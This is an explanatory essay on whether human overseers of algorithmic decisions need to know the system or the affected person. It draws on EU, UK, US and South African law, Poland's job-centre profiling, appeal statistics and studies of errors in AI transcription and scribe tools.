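The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, and most of its detailed requirements concern "high-risk" systems. These include many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They also include systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits and health services.

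Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight, and its current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must supply it in a form that enables overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and watch for malfunctions, to remain aware of automation bias, and to interpret the output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output "in any particular situation" and to stop the system.

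None of the five mentions knowledge of the affected person. The power to reverse an output comes closest, because using it sensibly requires some reason to think the output is wrong in that situation. But Article 14 does not require the overseer to look for such reasons. The article could be read to imply that duty, since its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and some overseers arguably can't do this without looking at the person. That reading is reasonable, but it largely leaves whoever writes the overseer's job description to decide when looking at the person is necessary.

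The provision on automation bias is also modest, since it concerns awareness, not behaviour. In the spacecraft experiment, most students who had only been warned that the aid could fail still overlooked the first fault it missed.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The article doesn't specify what competence is necessary, so for the woman's claim, a deployer might require the overseer to have a clinical background, or only to take a course on the software.

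Other duties in Article 26 fall on the organisation as a whole. It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, and if it has reason to think normal use may pose a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities. An analyst who traced the short predictions to interrupted stays could start this process without knowing any of the patients.

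The Act requires people to check individual results for one kind of system, software that identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The Act's clearest requirement to check the individual case may therefore not apply to some of the officials with the most power over the people they identify.

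### When the European duties start

As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026, mainly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as welfare and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

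Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits agency that installs a model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore wait until August 2030 before the Act requires its overseers to be able to understand the model's limitations.

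Under a weaker duty that already applies, organisations that provide or use AI must take measures to support "AI literacy" among their staff, taking into account the people on whom they will use the systems. Before the amendment, they had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as far as they could. Under the amended text, they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

### American health insurance and knowledge of the patient

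American rules on health insurance put more weight on the individual. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans for people in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans. A federal rule on how these plans make coverage decisions has applied since 1 January 2024, according to the law firm Reed Smith. It requires a plan to consider the patient's medical history, her doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes when deciding whether care is medically necessary. According to McDermott's *CMS Releases Guidance on Coverage Criteria, Use of AI and More*, the Medicare agency explained in the rule's preamble that plans must base decisions on "the circumstances of specific individuals" and not rely on software that ignores them.

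The agency applied this to AI in a February 2024 memo. Plans may use algorithms to assist with decisions, but the AAMC, which represents American medical colleges, quotes the memo as ruling out an algorithm that decides from data about many patients "instead of the individual patient's medical history", her doctor's advice or the notes on her care. The standard still shapes insurers' practice. In a June 2026 policy, the insurer Centene tells its Medicare plans to decide medical necessity "on a case-by-case basis" from the same three sources.

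All three sources are documents, so the reviewer needs to know the case but doesn't need to know the patient personally. A stranger with the complete file could comply, and would find the note about the stairs. The words "instead of" rule out a tool that looks only at how long similar patients stayed, but they don't clearly rule out one that reads the woman's own notes. This matters more now than when the agency wrote them, because current language models can read such notes. A separate Medicare rule still requires a physician or other suitable professional to review a refusal on medical grounds.

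California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, is more explicit about who must decide. It applies to state-regulated health plans and insurers, and it bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Any AI tool a plan uses in the process must also take account of the individual patient and may not rely "solely on a group dataset", but even a tool that meets this requirement may not make the decision.

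Both regimes also call for checks on the system itself, but they make the plan responsible for them. California requires plans to review their tools' performance and outcomes periodically. The Medicare memo, as quoted in Becker's *CMS issues AI guidance for Medicare Advantage plans*, tells plans to check that a tool is not perpetuating or introducing bias before using it. The clinician who reviews the woman's claim could therefore do her own part properly without learning anything about how the software reached 16 days.

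### What makes human involvement "meaningful"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that the law makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Where an organisation relies on an exception, people can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

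Under guidelines that European data protection regulators issued in 2017, a person's part in the decision counts only if it is meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and must consider several sources of information so that she doesn't rely too heavily on the machine's answer. If the insurer's employee sees only the 16-day prediction and signs the refusal, the regulators still consider the decision automated.

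The guidelines cover both kinds of knowledge but give little detail on either. An overseer who looks at several sources will usually learn facts about the claim. Competence might include knowing the software's weaknesses, but an organisation could also take it to mean expertise in insurance claims.

Levitina objects that the GDPR sets no standard for the quality of the human decision, so people have to accept whatever reviewer the organisation provides. She wants organisations to assess their reviewers' competence, knowledge and moral character as part of the same process they use to assess the software. She also points out that organisations have an incentive to show that a person was meaningfully involved, because the decision then falls outside Article 22 and they may feel free to tell the affected person less about the automation.

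Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive approach based on safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on automated decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. For significant automated decisions, Article 22C requires safeguards that let the affected person get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets ministers add detail through regulations.

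The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published new draft guidance on these provisions in *What is ADM?* (2026). One reason the ICO gives for the guidance, in its draft impact assessment from May, is evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. According to a summary for employers on the legal site Chambers, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Someone could meet both conditions while knowing nothing about the patient or the software.

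The right to make representations gives people a practical way to add information that is missing from the record. The woman can explain about the stairs in a sentence, but she is much less likely to be able to explain that the software learned from stays that ended too early.

### Tameside and the reliability of the machine

The safeguards in Article 22C do not apply when an official is meaningfully involved in the decision, even if the AI's recommendation strongly influenced her. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older rule of English law can cover these cases. (He is not the Huq who wrote *A Right to a Human Decision*.) Public authorities must make reasonable inquiries before they decide, and he thinks these should include inquiries about the AI.

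The duty takes its name from a 1970s dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate, so the Secretary of State doubted that the council could select the pupils in time. He ordered it to carry out an earlier plan for non-selective schools. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he hadn't found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

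Huq starts from the fact that the information an authority needs depends on how it reaches its decision. If it relies substantially on an AI's recommendation, whether the system is suitable and reliable may become central to whether the decision is rational. To make reasonable inquiry, the authority should then look beyond the facts of the individual case. How far it should look depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system.

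Under this last condition, knowledge of the case can partly make up for ignorance of the system. An official who works through the woman's file and reaches her own view relies less on the 16-day prediction, so she would have less need to know how good it is. If she mostly follows the prediction, the authority needs better grounds for trusting it.

Huq is arguing for how the law should apply, not describing settled law, and existing cases give authorities a lot of discretion. In a case about where to rebury King Richard III, the court held that it is primarily for the authority to decide what to find out. Even if further inquiries would have been sensible, a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. This is a version of the *Wednesbury* standard, under which courts overturn decisions only if they are irrational. A later immigration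 case partly supports Huq's argument, because the court held that full information matters more when an authority has wider discretion.

Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that the *Wednesbury* standard is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision. He suggests courts might review decisions more closely when AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the ordinary standard is adequate, because what counts as essential information already depends on the circumstances.

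The difference between them could decide a case. If Huq is right, an authority that bought the rehabilitation software without asking whether it worked would probably fail the ordinary standard. An authority that asked the vendor only for an average accuracy figure might well pass, although that figure wouldn't reveal that the past stays had been cut short. The closer review Craig suggests would be more likely to expose this. Either way, the duty falls on the authority, so the official handling the claim doesn't have to investigate the software herself if a colleague has done so.

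### Doubts about the legal model

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has questioned the assumptions behind rules of this kind. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve common assumptions that the EDPS considers mistaken: two about the technology, seven about how people and machines interact, and three about how overseers behave. The paper expressly does not interpret the law, but several of the assumptions bear on what legislators can expect of a reviewer.

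A decision can still be automated even if a human supervises it. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) thinks the organisation should presume the system is acting autonomously and organise effective oversight accordingly. Overseers may also not know when to intervene, or even whether they are allowed to, because organisations often give them no clear instructions.

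A third assumption is that human oversight can make up for a poor system. The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in several cases. Its suppliers assumed that oncologists would catch the mistakes, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it confidently. These doctors had medical expertise and their own patients' records. If the EDPS's account is right, the example is evidence against the claim that knowing the case is enough for oversight.

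The training that the EDPS recommends is mostly about the system: how it works, its limits, examples of its failures, and how to respond to the most common ones. But it also covers the purpose of the oversight, the kind of mistake to look out for most, and criteria for decisions that have no objectively right answer. The EDPS also wants systems to hand unusual cases to a person. A welfare system, for example, should alert staff when income records conflict with what the claimant declared, or when someone has undocumented hardship. Software can detect conflicting records, but it is harder to see how it could recognise hardship that nobody has recorded, so that part of the proposal still depends on somebody hearing from the claimant.

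Constantino (2022) tested the draft of Article 14 against conditions in frontline agencies, such as police departments, in *Exploring article 14 of the EU AI proposal*. Constantino argues that the article may fail there and could harm fundamental rights, partly because it puts little emphasis on overseers' responsibilities. The final Act partly addresses this criticism by requiring deployers, in Article 26, to choose competent overseers and to train and support them.

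Article 14 still doesn't match frontline work as Lipsky described it. A police officer often decides based on what he has just seen and heard, and he can't learn from a general account of a tool's limitations what a frightened witness left out of her statement. The article gives him the power to overrule the tool but doesn't require his force to make sure he has used what he learned at the scene.

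The police examples in the EDPS paper support both sides. In the Basque Country, police officers and judges reportedly lacked the training to interpret a tool that predicts severe partner violence, and sometimes followed it uncritically. Article 14 is aimed at this problem, since it requires that overseers be able to interpret the output. In Durham, in England, officers could decide for themselves whether to charge a suspect or send him to a rehabilitation programme, but they frequently followed a tool's risk category. The authority to disagree was evidently not enough to make them do so often.

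An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police accepted its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. Like any count of overrides, that figure doesn't show whether the officers were right. To judge that, an auditor would need to know what happened to the women and whether the officers had information that should have changed the result.

### The refusal under each set of rules

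Suppose the woman's claim arose under each of these laws in turn, with a public health authority as the payer in Britain. The last two columns show whether someone following the rules would probably discover each problem.

| Rules | What the reviewer or organisation must find out | The stairs | The interrupted stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, once it applies | What the software can and can't do, and how to interpret its prediction | Only if the overseer chooses to open the notes | Perhaps, if the provider knows and discloses it |
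| GDPR guidelines | What sources other than the prediction show about her claim | Probably | Probably not |
| Medicare Advantage | Her history, her doctor's recommendation and the notes; whether the tool is biased | Yes | Probably not |
| California | Her history, circumstances and doctor's recommendation; how the tool performs over time | Yes | Perhaps, in a periodic review |
| UK Article 22C, if nobody was meaningfully involved | What she says when she contests the refusal | If she mentions them | Probably not |
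| Tameside duty, if Huq is right | The facts of her claim, and whether the software is reliable enough for the use made of it | Probably | Perhaps, if the authority relied on it heavily |

The Medicare check for bias would probably miss the interrupted stays because such checks usually compare groups. If the software shortens nearly everyone's predicted stay by a similar amount, it could treat men and women, or Black and white patients, alike and still be wrong about most of them. A California plan's periodic review could miss the problem too. If the plan judges the software by comparing predicted stays with actual ones, and actual stays end when the plan stops paying, the software will look accurate.

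Under the American rules, the woman would probably get her two weeks, since the reviewer has to read the therapist's note. The software would also recommend refusing the next patient, and if that patient's therapist had written less, the refusal might stand. An overseer trained on the software's limitations under Article 14 might know to distrust all such refusals, but would still have to read the notes to find out which patients weren't ready to go home.

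## Workload, authority and appeals

Between 2014 and 2019, job centres in Poland used an algorithm to decide what help an unemployed person could apply for. A counsellor met each person, asked most of the questions whose answers fed the algorithm, and could change the result. Counsellors were well placed to notice what the records left out, but according to ministry figures they changed only 0.58 percent of the results.

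### How Poland sorted the unemployed

In *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018), the Warsaw sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe how the system worked. The software used existing records to answer eight of the 24 questions, such as those about the person's age, education and time out of work. The counsellor asked the rest and chose the nearest reply from a fixed list. Each reply earned points, which the software combined into two scores, "distance from labour market" and "job readiness". These scores determined which of three profiles the person received. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, gives the share of people in each profile.

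| Profile | Judged prospects of work | Help available | Share of the unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Best | A limited range, including subsidies to start a business | 2% |
| II | Middling | The widest range, though funds were short | 65% |
| III | Worst | No regular programmes, only special ones that job centres rarely ran | 33% |

The people with the worst prospects therefore had access to the least help. The ministry refused to publish the formula until an administrative court ruled against it in 2016. Internal documents showed that the designers had tuned the formula to sort people into three groups in fixed proportions, originally 20, 60 and 20 percent. They had not estimated anyone's chances of finding work. A counsellor could know a client well and never discover this, because no single result would reveal it.

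Counsellors could see other problems in their daily work. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work left out homelessness and criminal records. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that for a homeless person she ticked "too much competition" if the main problem was having no address, and poor "self-presentation" if it was hygiene. Others looked for a listed problem that went with homelessness, such as bad health, or made sure the person was put in profile III whatever the score.

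The ministry advised counsellors not to show people the questionnaire or the list of replies, in case they cheated. People therefore could not see or correct the reply the counsellor had ticked. One interviewee did not know that there were three profiles, or which one he had.

### Why counsellors rarely changed a result

Counsellors knew they had the authority to change a profile, and 49.3 percent of them had done so at least once. That fits with 0.58 percent of profiles being changed. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people per counsellor, so each would have changed one or two profiles on average. The share of profiles changed was higher in later counts but still below 4 percent.

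Not all of the staff trusted the algorithm, either. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), a report on Polish welfare technology, cites an official evaluation in which 44 percent of job-centre staff called the tool useless for their everyday work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, also found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it. Automation bias can't fully explain why staff follow the algorithm's advice if they don't believe it.

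Research on over-reliance has mostly looked for causes in the overseer's mind. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that this research has neglected the overseer's circumstances, and identifies four groups of factors that shaped oversight in Poland: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The table below roughly sorts the facts reported about the job centres into these groups, though some would fit in more than one.

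| Group | In the Polish job centres |
|---|---|
| Policy | The ministry promoted the tool as objective, in contrast to counsellors' "subjective" judgement |
| Organisation | Each counsellor had a heavy caseload, and many interviews took place in shared offices |
| Professionalism | Some staff treated the computer's answer as final, while others treated it as one part of their own assessment |
| Technology | The software asked for a written reason for every change and warned that it recorded them all |

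Policy also influenced what counsellors looked for. In its training material, the ministry told them they could change a profile if a person's attitude did not match his answers. This encouraged them to use their observations to catch people lying rather than to find out what the questionnaire had missed.

Having to give written reasons changes the earlier rule for overrides, which was to override when the probability of an error, p, exceeds k / (k + m). (Here k is the cost of a wrong override and m that of an uncorrected error.) Suppose that overriding also costs the counsellor something herself, c, in time and in the risk of awkward questions from the ministry. She will override only when

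p > (k + c) / (k + m).

If k and m are both 1 and c is 0.5, her threshold rises from 50 to 75 percent. She would then knowingly accept many results that are more likely wrong than right. Knowing more about the client would help only when it made her very sure.

Asking for reasons has advantages too. It could discourage the kind of unexplained override that made most bail judges perform worse than their algorithm, and it gives analysts something to study. The problem in Poland was that accepting a result required no explanation. An agency could also ask for reasons for a random sample of accepted results, so that agreeing isn't always easier.

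Counsellors could also influence the result without overruling it, by choosing the replies that would produce the profile they wanted. The count of changed profiles therefore understates how much they used their own judgement. But this workaround puts false data in the ministry's database. An analyst looking there for the causes of unemployment would find "too much competition" where the real cause was that a man had nowhere to live. Even if the counsellor's knowledge helped that man, it would not help anyone fix the questionnaire.

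None of this shows how many profiles were wrong, or whether the changed ones were better. Since the profiles did not measure anyone's need for help or chance of a job, it isn't clear what a correct profile would have been. The system ended without any counsellor having to prove it wrong. Panoptykon, a digital-rights organisation, persuaded Poland's Human Rights Commissioner to take the matter to the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018 the Tribunal ruled against the system because the rules on using people's data were not in the statute itself. The government abandoned the system in 2019.

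### What it would cost to know everyone

Lipsky had already described frontline workers with too many clients to know them well. In December 2014, the average profiling interview in Poland took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. The workload was unusually heavy because job centres had to profile everyone already registered as well as people newly registering. But interviews did not get longer afterwards, and in 2015, 69 percent took four minutes or less.

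The figure of 234 people per counsellor allows a rough estimate of the time better checking would take. If a counsellor works 1,700 hours a year and can spend a tenth of them, or 170 hours, checking profiles, she has about 44 minutes a year for each person. She could read the file and have one proper conversation, which would be enough to learn about a missing address or a sick parent.

A job centre counsellor with 234 people would not have enough time to get to know each of them. The special advisers at Georgia State met each student about ten times. If each meeting lasted half an hour, ten meetings with each of the 234 people would take 1,170 hours, more than two-thirds of the counsellor's year. The university could spread its meetings over four years, but a job centre aims to find people work much sooner.

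If she checks only one person in ten, she has more than seven hours for each, enough for ten half-hour meetings and two hours on the file. But as with the woodpeckers, how much this helps depends on knowing where the system does badly. She could start with homeless people, for example, though she would still miss anyone whose problem is not of a known type.

An agency can also use the algorithm only to prioritize staff attention. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) reports that the employment service in Flanders used risk scores only to help staff decide whom to contact first. Someone with a wrongly low score might wait longer for a call, but the score would not bar her from a training course. Staff then need to know less about each person to prevent serious harm, because a wrong score does less damage.

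Hiring more staff is the obvious alternative. Germany's federal employment agency created a natural experiment when it hired 490 extra caseworkers for 14 of its 779 offices. Hainmueller, Hofmann and colleagues (2016) found in *Do Lower Caseloads Improve the Performance of Public Employment Services?* that unemployment fell in the areas those offices served and people found work sooner. Savings on benefits covered the cost of the new staff after about ten months.

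The German caseworkers used some of the extra time to find more vacancies. They also monitored people more closely and imposed more sanctions. The study is good evidence that lower caseloads can pay for themselves, but it did not test whether caseworkers with more time catch an algorithm's errors. The Georgia State trial comes closer to testing this because its special advisers had lighter caseloads and used risk-flagging software, but it can't separate the effect of time from that of their training.

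Extra time can also go to other work. The OECD's *Capacity assessment of the Public Employment Services* reports that the number of clients per employee in Polish labour offices fell from 95 in 2014 to 48 in 2022, mainly because unemployment fell. (The figure of 234 counts only the counsellors who handled people's cases.) Yet staff told the OECD that they were doing more and more administrative work, including detailed reports and new kinds of client assessment.

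### Should the institution answer for the system?

Green concludes from problems like these that governments should stop relying on individual overseers to make algorithms safe. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human input. All three approaches assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues that the great majority of studies suggest they can't do so reliably.

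Having an overseer who can't do the job makes a bad system look safe. It also gives the agency and the vendor someone to blame, usually a frontline worker who had no part in choosing the software.

Green's alternative is institutional oversight, which takes place before an agency uses an algorithm. The agency must explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. If the algorithm would violate fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency may not use it, even if a person checks every result. The agency must also produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It then publishes the justification, and may not use the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review the justification and a democratic process has approved it.

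Poland shows why the order matters. The ministry tested its questionnaire in 24 job centres in 2013 and could have checked then whether counsellors corrected bad results. The profiling law that parliament passed the next year did not contain the formula. Under Green's procedure, the ministry would have had to defend the fixed proportions in public before it sorted anyone, and outsiders could have objected to them without knowing any unemployed people.

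The proposal has two difficulties. The first is that the best evidence about overseers comes from real use. The Colorado child-protection trial produced the kind of evidence Green asks for, but the county could get it only by giving caseworkers the score for real families. A regulator could allow a limited trial first, though the people in the trial would still bear the risk. The second is that systems and circumstances change after approval. Allegheny County's faulty queries, for example, might have passed any review that examined only the design.

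The positive results from Colorado and Allegheny also make Green's first claim look too sweeping. They do not weaken his demand for evidence, because many other overseers did badly and an agency can find out whether its own do well only by testing them.

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people than on the interaction between one person and one machine, which is where most accounts locate oversight. Banks names three kinds of relationship in particular: among the professionals who use an AI, between those professionals and its developers, and between the professionals and the people their decisions affect.

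The argument draws on the organisation scholars Pakarinen and Huising, who hold that expertise exists in interactions and is not simply something a professional possesses. If so, a caseworker's ability to question a risk score depends partly on whom she can talk to about it. Banks worries that AI may weaken those contacts. A precise score or a fluent written answer can make a professional feel less need to ask a colleague. She may also get used to software that agrees with her and become less willing to hear criticism.

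Contact with developers matters because users can notice faults that they cannot repair. Pakarinen and Huising describe professionals who help collect and patch data, and who monitor models with technologists. A Polish counsellor working this way could have told the developers that homelessness was missing from the list, and they could have added it. Instead, her main contact with the people behind the software was a warning that they could see her changes.

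Both accounts can explain the Polish failure, so the case does not favour either. They disagree about what would have happened if the ministry had kept the algorithm but treated its counsellors better. On Green's account, the counsellors would probably still have been unreliable, and a justification should have been required before the system started. On Banks's account, regular discussions with colleagues, developers and unemployed people could have made them better overseers.

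An agency could test this with a system it already uses. It could randomly choose half of its offices to hold weekly case discussions, give staff a named developer who must answer their reports, and set up regular meetings with affected people. The other offices would get the same number of extra staff hours without these arrangements, so that extra time alone couldn't explain any difference between the groups. Researchers would have to measure harm in both groups using records from outside the agency, as the Colorado researchers did with hospital visits.

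If harm fell in the first group, Green's pessimism about overseers would need revising. If staff felt more confident but harm stayed the same, that would count against Banks's account. Testing Green's own proposal would require comparing agencies that must justify their systems in advance with similar agencies that need not, because its main benefit would be preventing harmful systems from starting. Even a good result for Banks would not make prior justification pointless, because no number of case discussions would have made it sensible to sort unemployed people by quota.

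### Asking the person who knows

The claimant usually knows the most about a claim, and appeals let an agency use that knowledge without having to get to know every claimant. A formal right to human review is not enough, because the claimant must also find out about the decision and be able to tell someone with the power to change it what is missing. Poland had no appeal against a profile, and South Africa's appeal did not let people add information.

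The Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 and now pays R370 a month (about $23) to working-age adults with very little income. Since April 2022, people have had to apply online. The social security agency checks applications against government databases and bank accounts. The North Gauteng High Court's judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) records that under the April 2022 rules, the bank check prevailed if it disagreed with the databases.

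A bank account shows that money arrived but not why. Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar, writes in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that any deposit could count as income, including a temporary loan or money received on someone else's behalf. Gaffley is a director of an organisation that has joined the case as a friend of the court, so he is not neutral. The problem he describes is the same as that of the claimant whose sister lent her money, but on a national scale.

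Such a claimant could have cleared up the mistake with a sentence of explanation and perhaps a note from her sister. But from August 2021 the rules barred people from submitting new evidence on appeal. In court, the government conceded that an appeal could consider only what was on the application form. Judge Leonard Twala thought this too narrow and said the process should allow further evidence and be a complete rehearing of the claim.

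His January 2025 judgment found several of the grant's rules unconstitutional. According to Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025), a law firm's summary, the judgment required the government to let unsuccessful applicants present new information on appeal. The Institute for Economic Justice, one of the two organisations that brought the case, says in *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) that the court also found the bank checks and the flawed database checks unlawful.

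The government appealed. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026, reserved judgment, and had still not ruled by late November, as Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. About eight million people receive the grant, and the government says it can't finish its plans for a permanent replacement until the court decides.

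The organisations challenging the rules said at the hearing that the databases wrongly excluded people 33 percent of the time and that 99 percent of appeals failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). These figures come from one side in a lawsuit. Even if the second is roughly right, it would be weak evidence that the original refusals were correct, because an appeal that reviews the same form and the same deposits will usually reach the same answer.

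Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when the new rules came in. The government had also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 a month, so many people lost the grant because the rules were stricter rather than because the software misread their accounts.

Poland's health service makes better use of what people know. Since 2013, its e-WUŚ system has checked patients' insurance before each visit, and GISWatch reports that bad data caused thousands of mistakes. A patient shown as uninsured can sign a statement that the system is wrong and see the doctor anyway. She then has two weeks to send proof, usually a payslip. The receptionist can accept her statement without knowing her or the database.

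GISWatch says the procedure works well in most cases but can fail migrants without a national identity number and homeless people without documents. It also depends on staff who are willing to use it. In 2018 the Polish press reported that medical staff had refused to treat the ill daughter of a Romani woman after the system wrongly showed no insurance. The mother presumably knew more about her insurance than the staff did, but they were prejudiced against her.

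### What appeal figures can show

The results of appeals don't show how often a system is wrong, because they leave out the decisions that nobody appealed. In American health insurance, for example, most refusals go unappealed. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, reported in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) that the insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the refusals, and 81.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

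About four out of five appeals succeeded, but if they were all decided correctly, the share of all refusals that were wrong could still be anywhere from 10 to 98 percent. Out of every 1,000 refusals, people appealed about 117, of which 96 succeeded and 21 failed. At least 96 refusals were therefore wrong, and as many as 979 could have been, because nobody appealed the other 883.

The appealed refusals were probably not typical. Someone with a strong case and a persistent doctor is more likely to appeal, which would make the success rate of appeals higher than the error rate among all refusals. But a frail patient with an equally strong case may give up, so the other 883 refusals were not necessarily sound. Some successful appeals also included documents that the insurer hadn't seen. Those refusals may have been reasonable on the information available, even though the patients should have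 had the care.

Even a perfect count of wrong refusals would leave out wrong approvals, because people rarely appeal when they get something they weren't entitled to. These figures also include refusals by the insurers' staff, so they do not measure the accuracy of software.

A better method is to investigate a random sample of all refusals, including those nobody appealed, by contacting people and asking what the file leaves out. A sample of 400 would give the share of wrong refusals to within about five percentage points. Investigating all 400 would take one official less than 300 hours at 44 minutes each, the time available per client in the Polish estimate.

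## Language models and AI agents: hard cases for both views

Investigators who ask a claimant what her file leaves out still tend to trust what is in it. That trust is less safe now that language models write many of the notes. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from the Christian policy charity CARE, cites research that found 85 British local authorities use AI transcription tools in social care. The tool records a conversation, and a language model turns the recording into an official note.

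### Notes that a model writes

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, interviewed 39 people about AI transcription tools, most of them social workers in England and Scotland who had used the tools. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, described the findings at a February 2026 webinar, transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* One social worker found that a draft note mentioned symptoms of suicidal ideation, which nobody had talked about, and deleted the passage before the note reached the council's system. Other notes contained the wrong names. Some focused on the weather or a pet when the social worker wanted a record of parents' arguments that were distressing a child.

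The social worker could spot the invented symptoms because she had been in the conversation. A colleague who opened the file a year later would have had no reason to doubt them. To catch the error, someone had to have been at that one meeting. They didn't need to know the person well, but reading the complete file would not have been enough.

Doctors use similar tools, usually called AI scribes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had physicians in California check 356 draft notes of their own visits in the summer of 2024. Of these drafts, 18 percent left out something the physician would have included, 11.5 percent contained something invented, and 9.3 percent misattributed or wrongly included something from the conversation. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. About one draft in 19 had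 an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

Omissions are probably the hardest errors for a checker to notice, because nothing on the page points to what is missing. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, gave seven commercial scribes recordings of eight acted consultations and compared the summaries with a checked transcript. Omissions made up 84 percent of the errors. Only 5 percent of omissions were serious, compared with 19 percent of inventions, but omissions were common enough to account for 60 percent of all serious errors. A social worker who goes through a draft line by line checks only what it contains, so she would do better to jot down the main points of the meeting before opening the draft.

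Both studies used tools from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may well be more accurate. Nobody knows how common the errors are in social care, because councils have mostly evaluated how much time the tools save. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), a report by England's patient watchdog, Healthwatch, adds that it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians writing their own notes.

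People also vary widely in how carefully they check. Some of the social workers Bruff's team interviewed spent two minutes skimming a note for glaring errors. Others checked so thoroughly that the tool saved them no time. None thought that errors were getting through in their own work, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records. In California, physicians made no changes to 15 percent of the 960 notes that had editing data. They may not have been careless, since they found nothing wrong with 68 percent of the drafts they formally assessed.

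Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the same webinar that his staff must edit every note and take ownership of it. Their managers then check that the records are personal to the child or family and don't look as if an AI wrote them. A manager who wasn't at the meeting can judge that, but she can't tell whether the child said what the note reports, and an invented detail might even make the note seem more personal.

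A doctor who was present at a consultation can also miss errors in the note. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, two scribes processed simulated consultations in which an interpreter had made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes, including eight of the ten made in translating the patient's words. The other carried over 12, including all ten. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would have heard the same mistranslations, so the note would match her memory.

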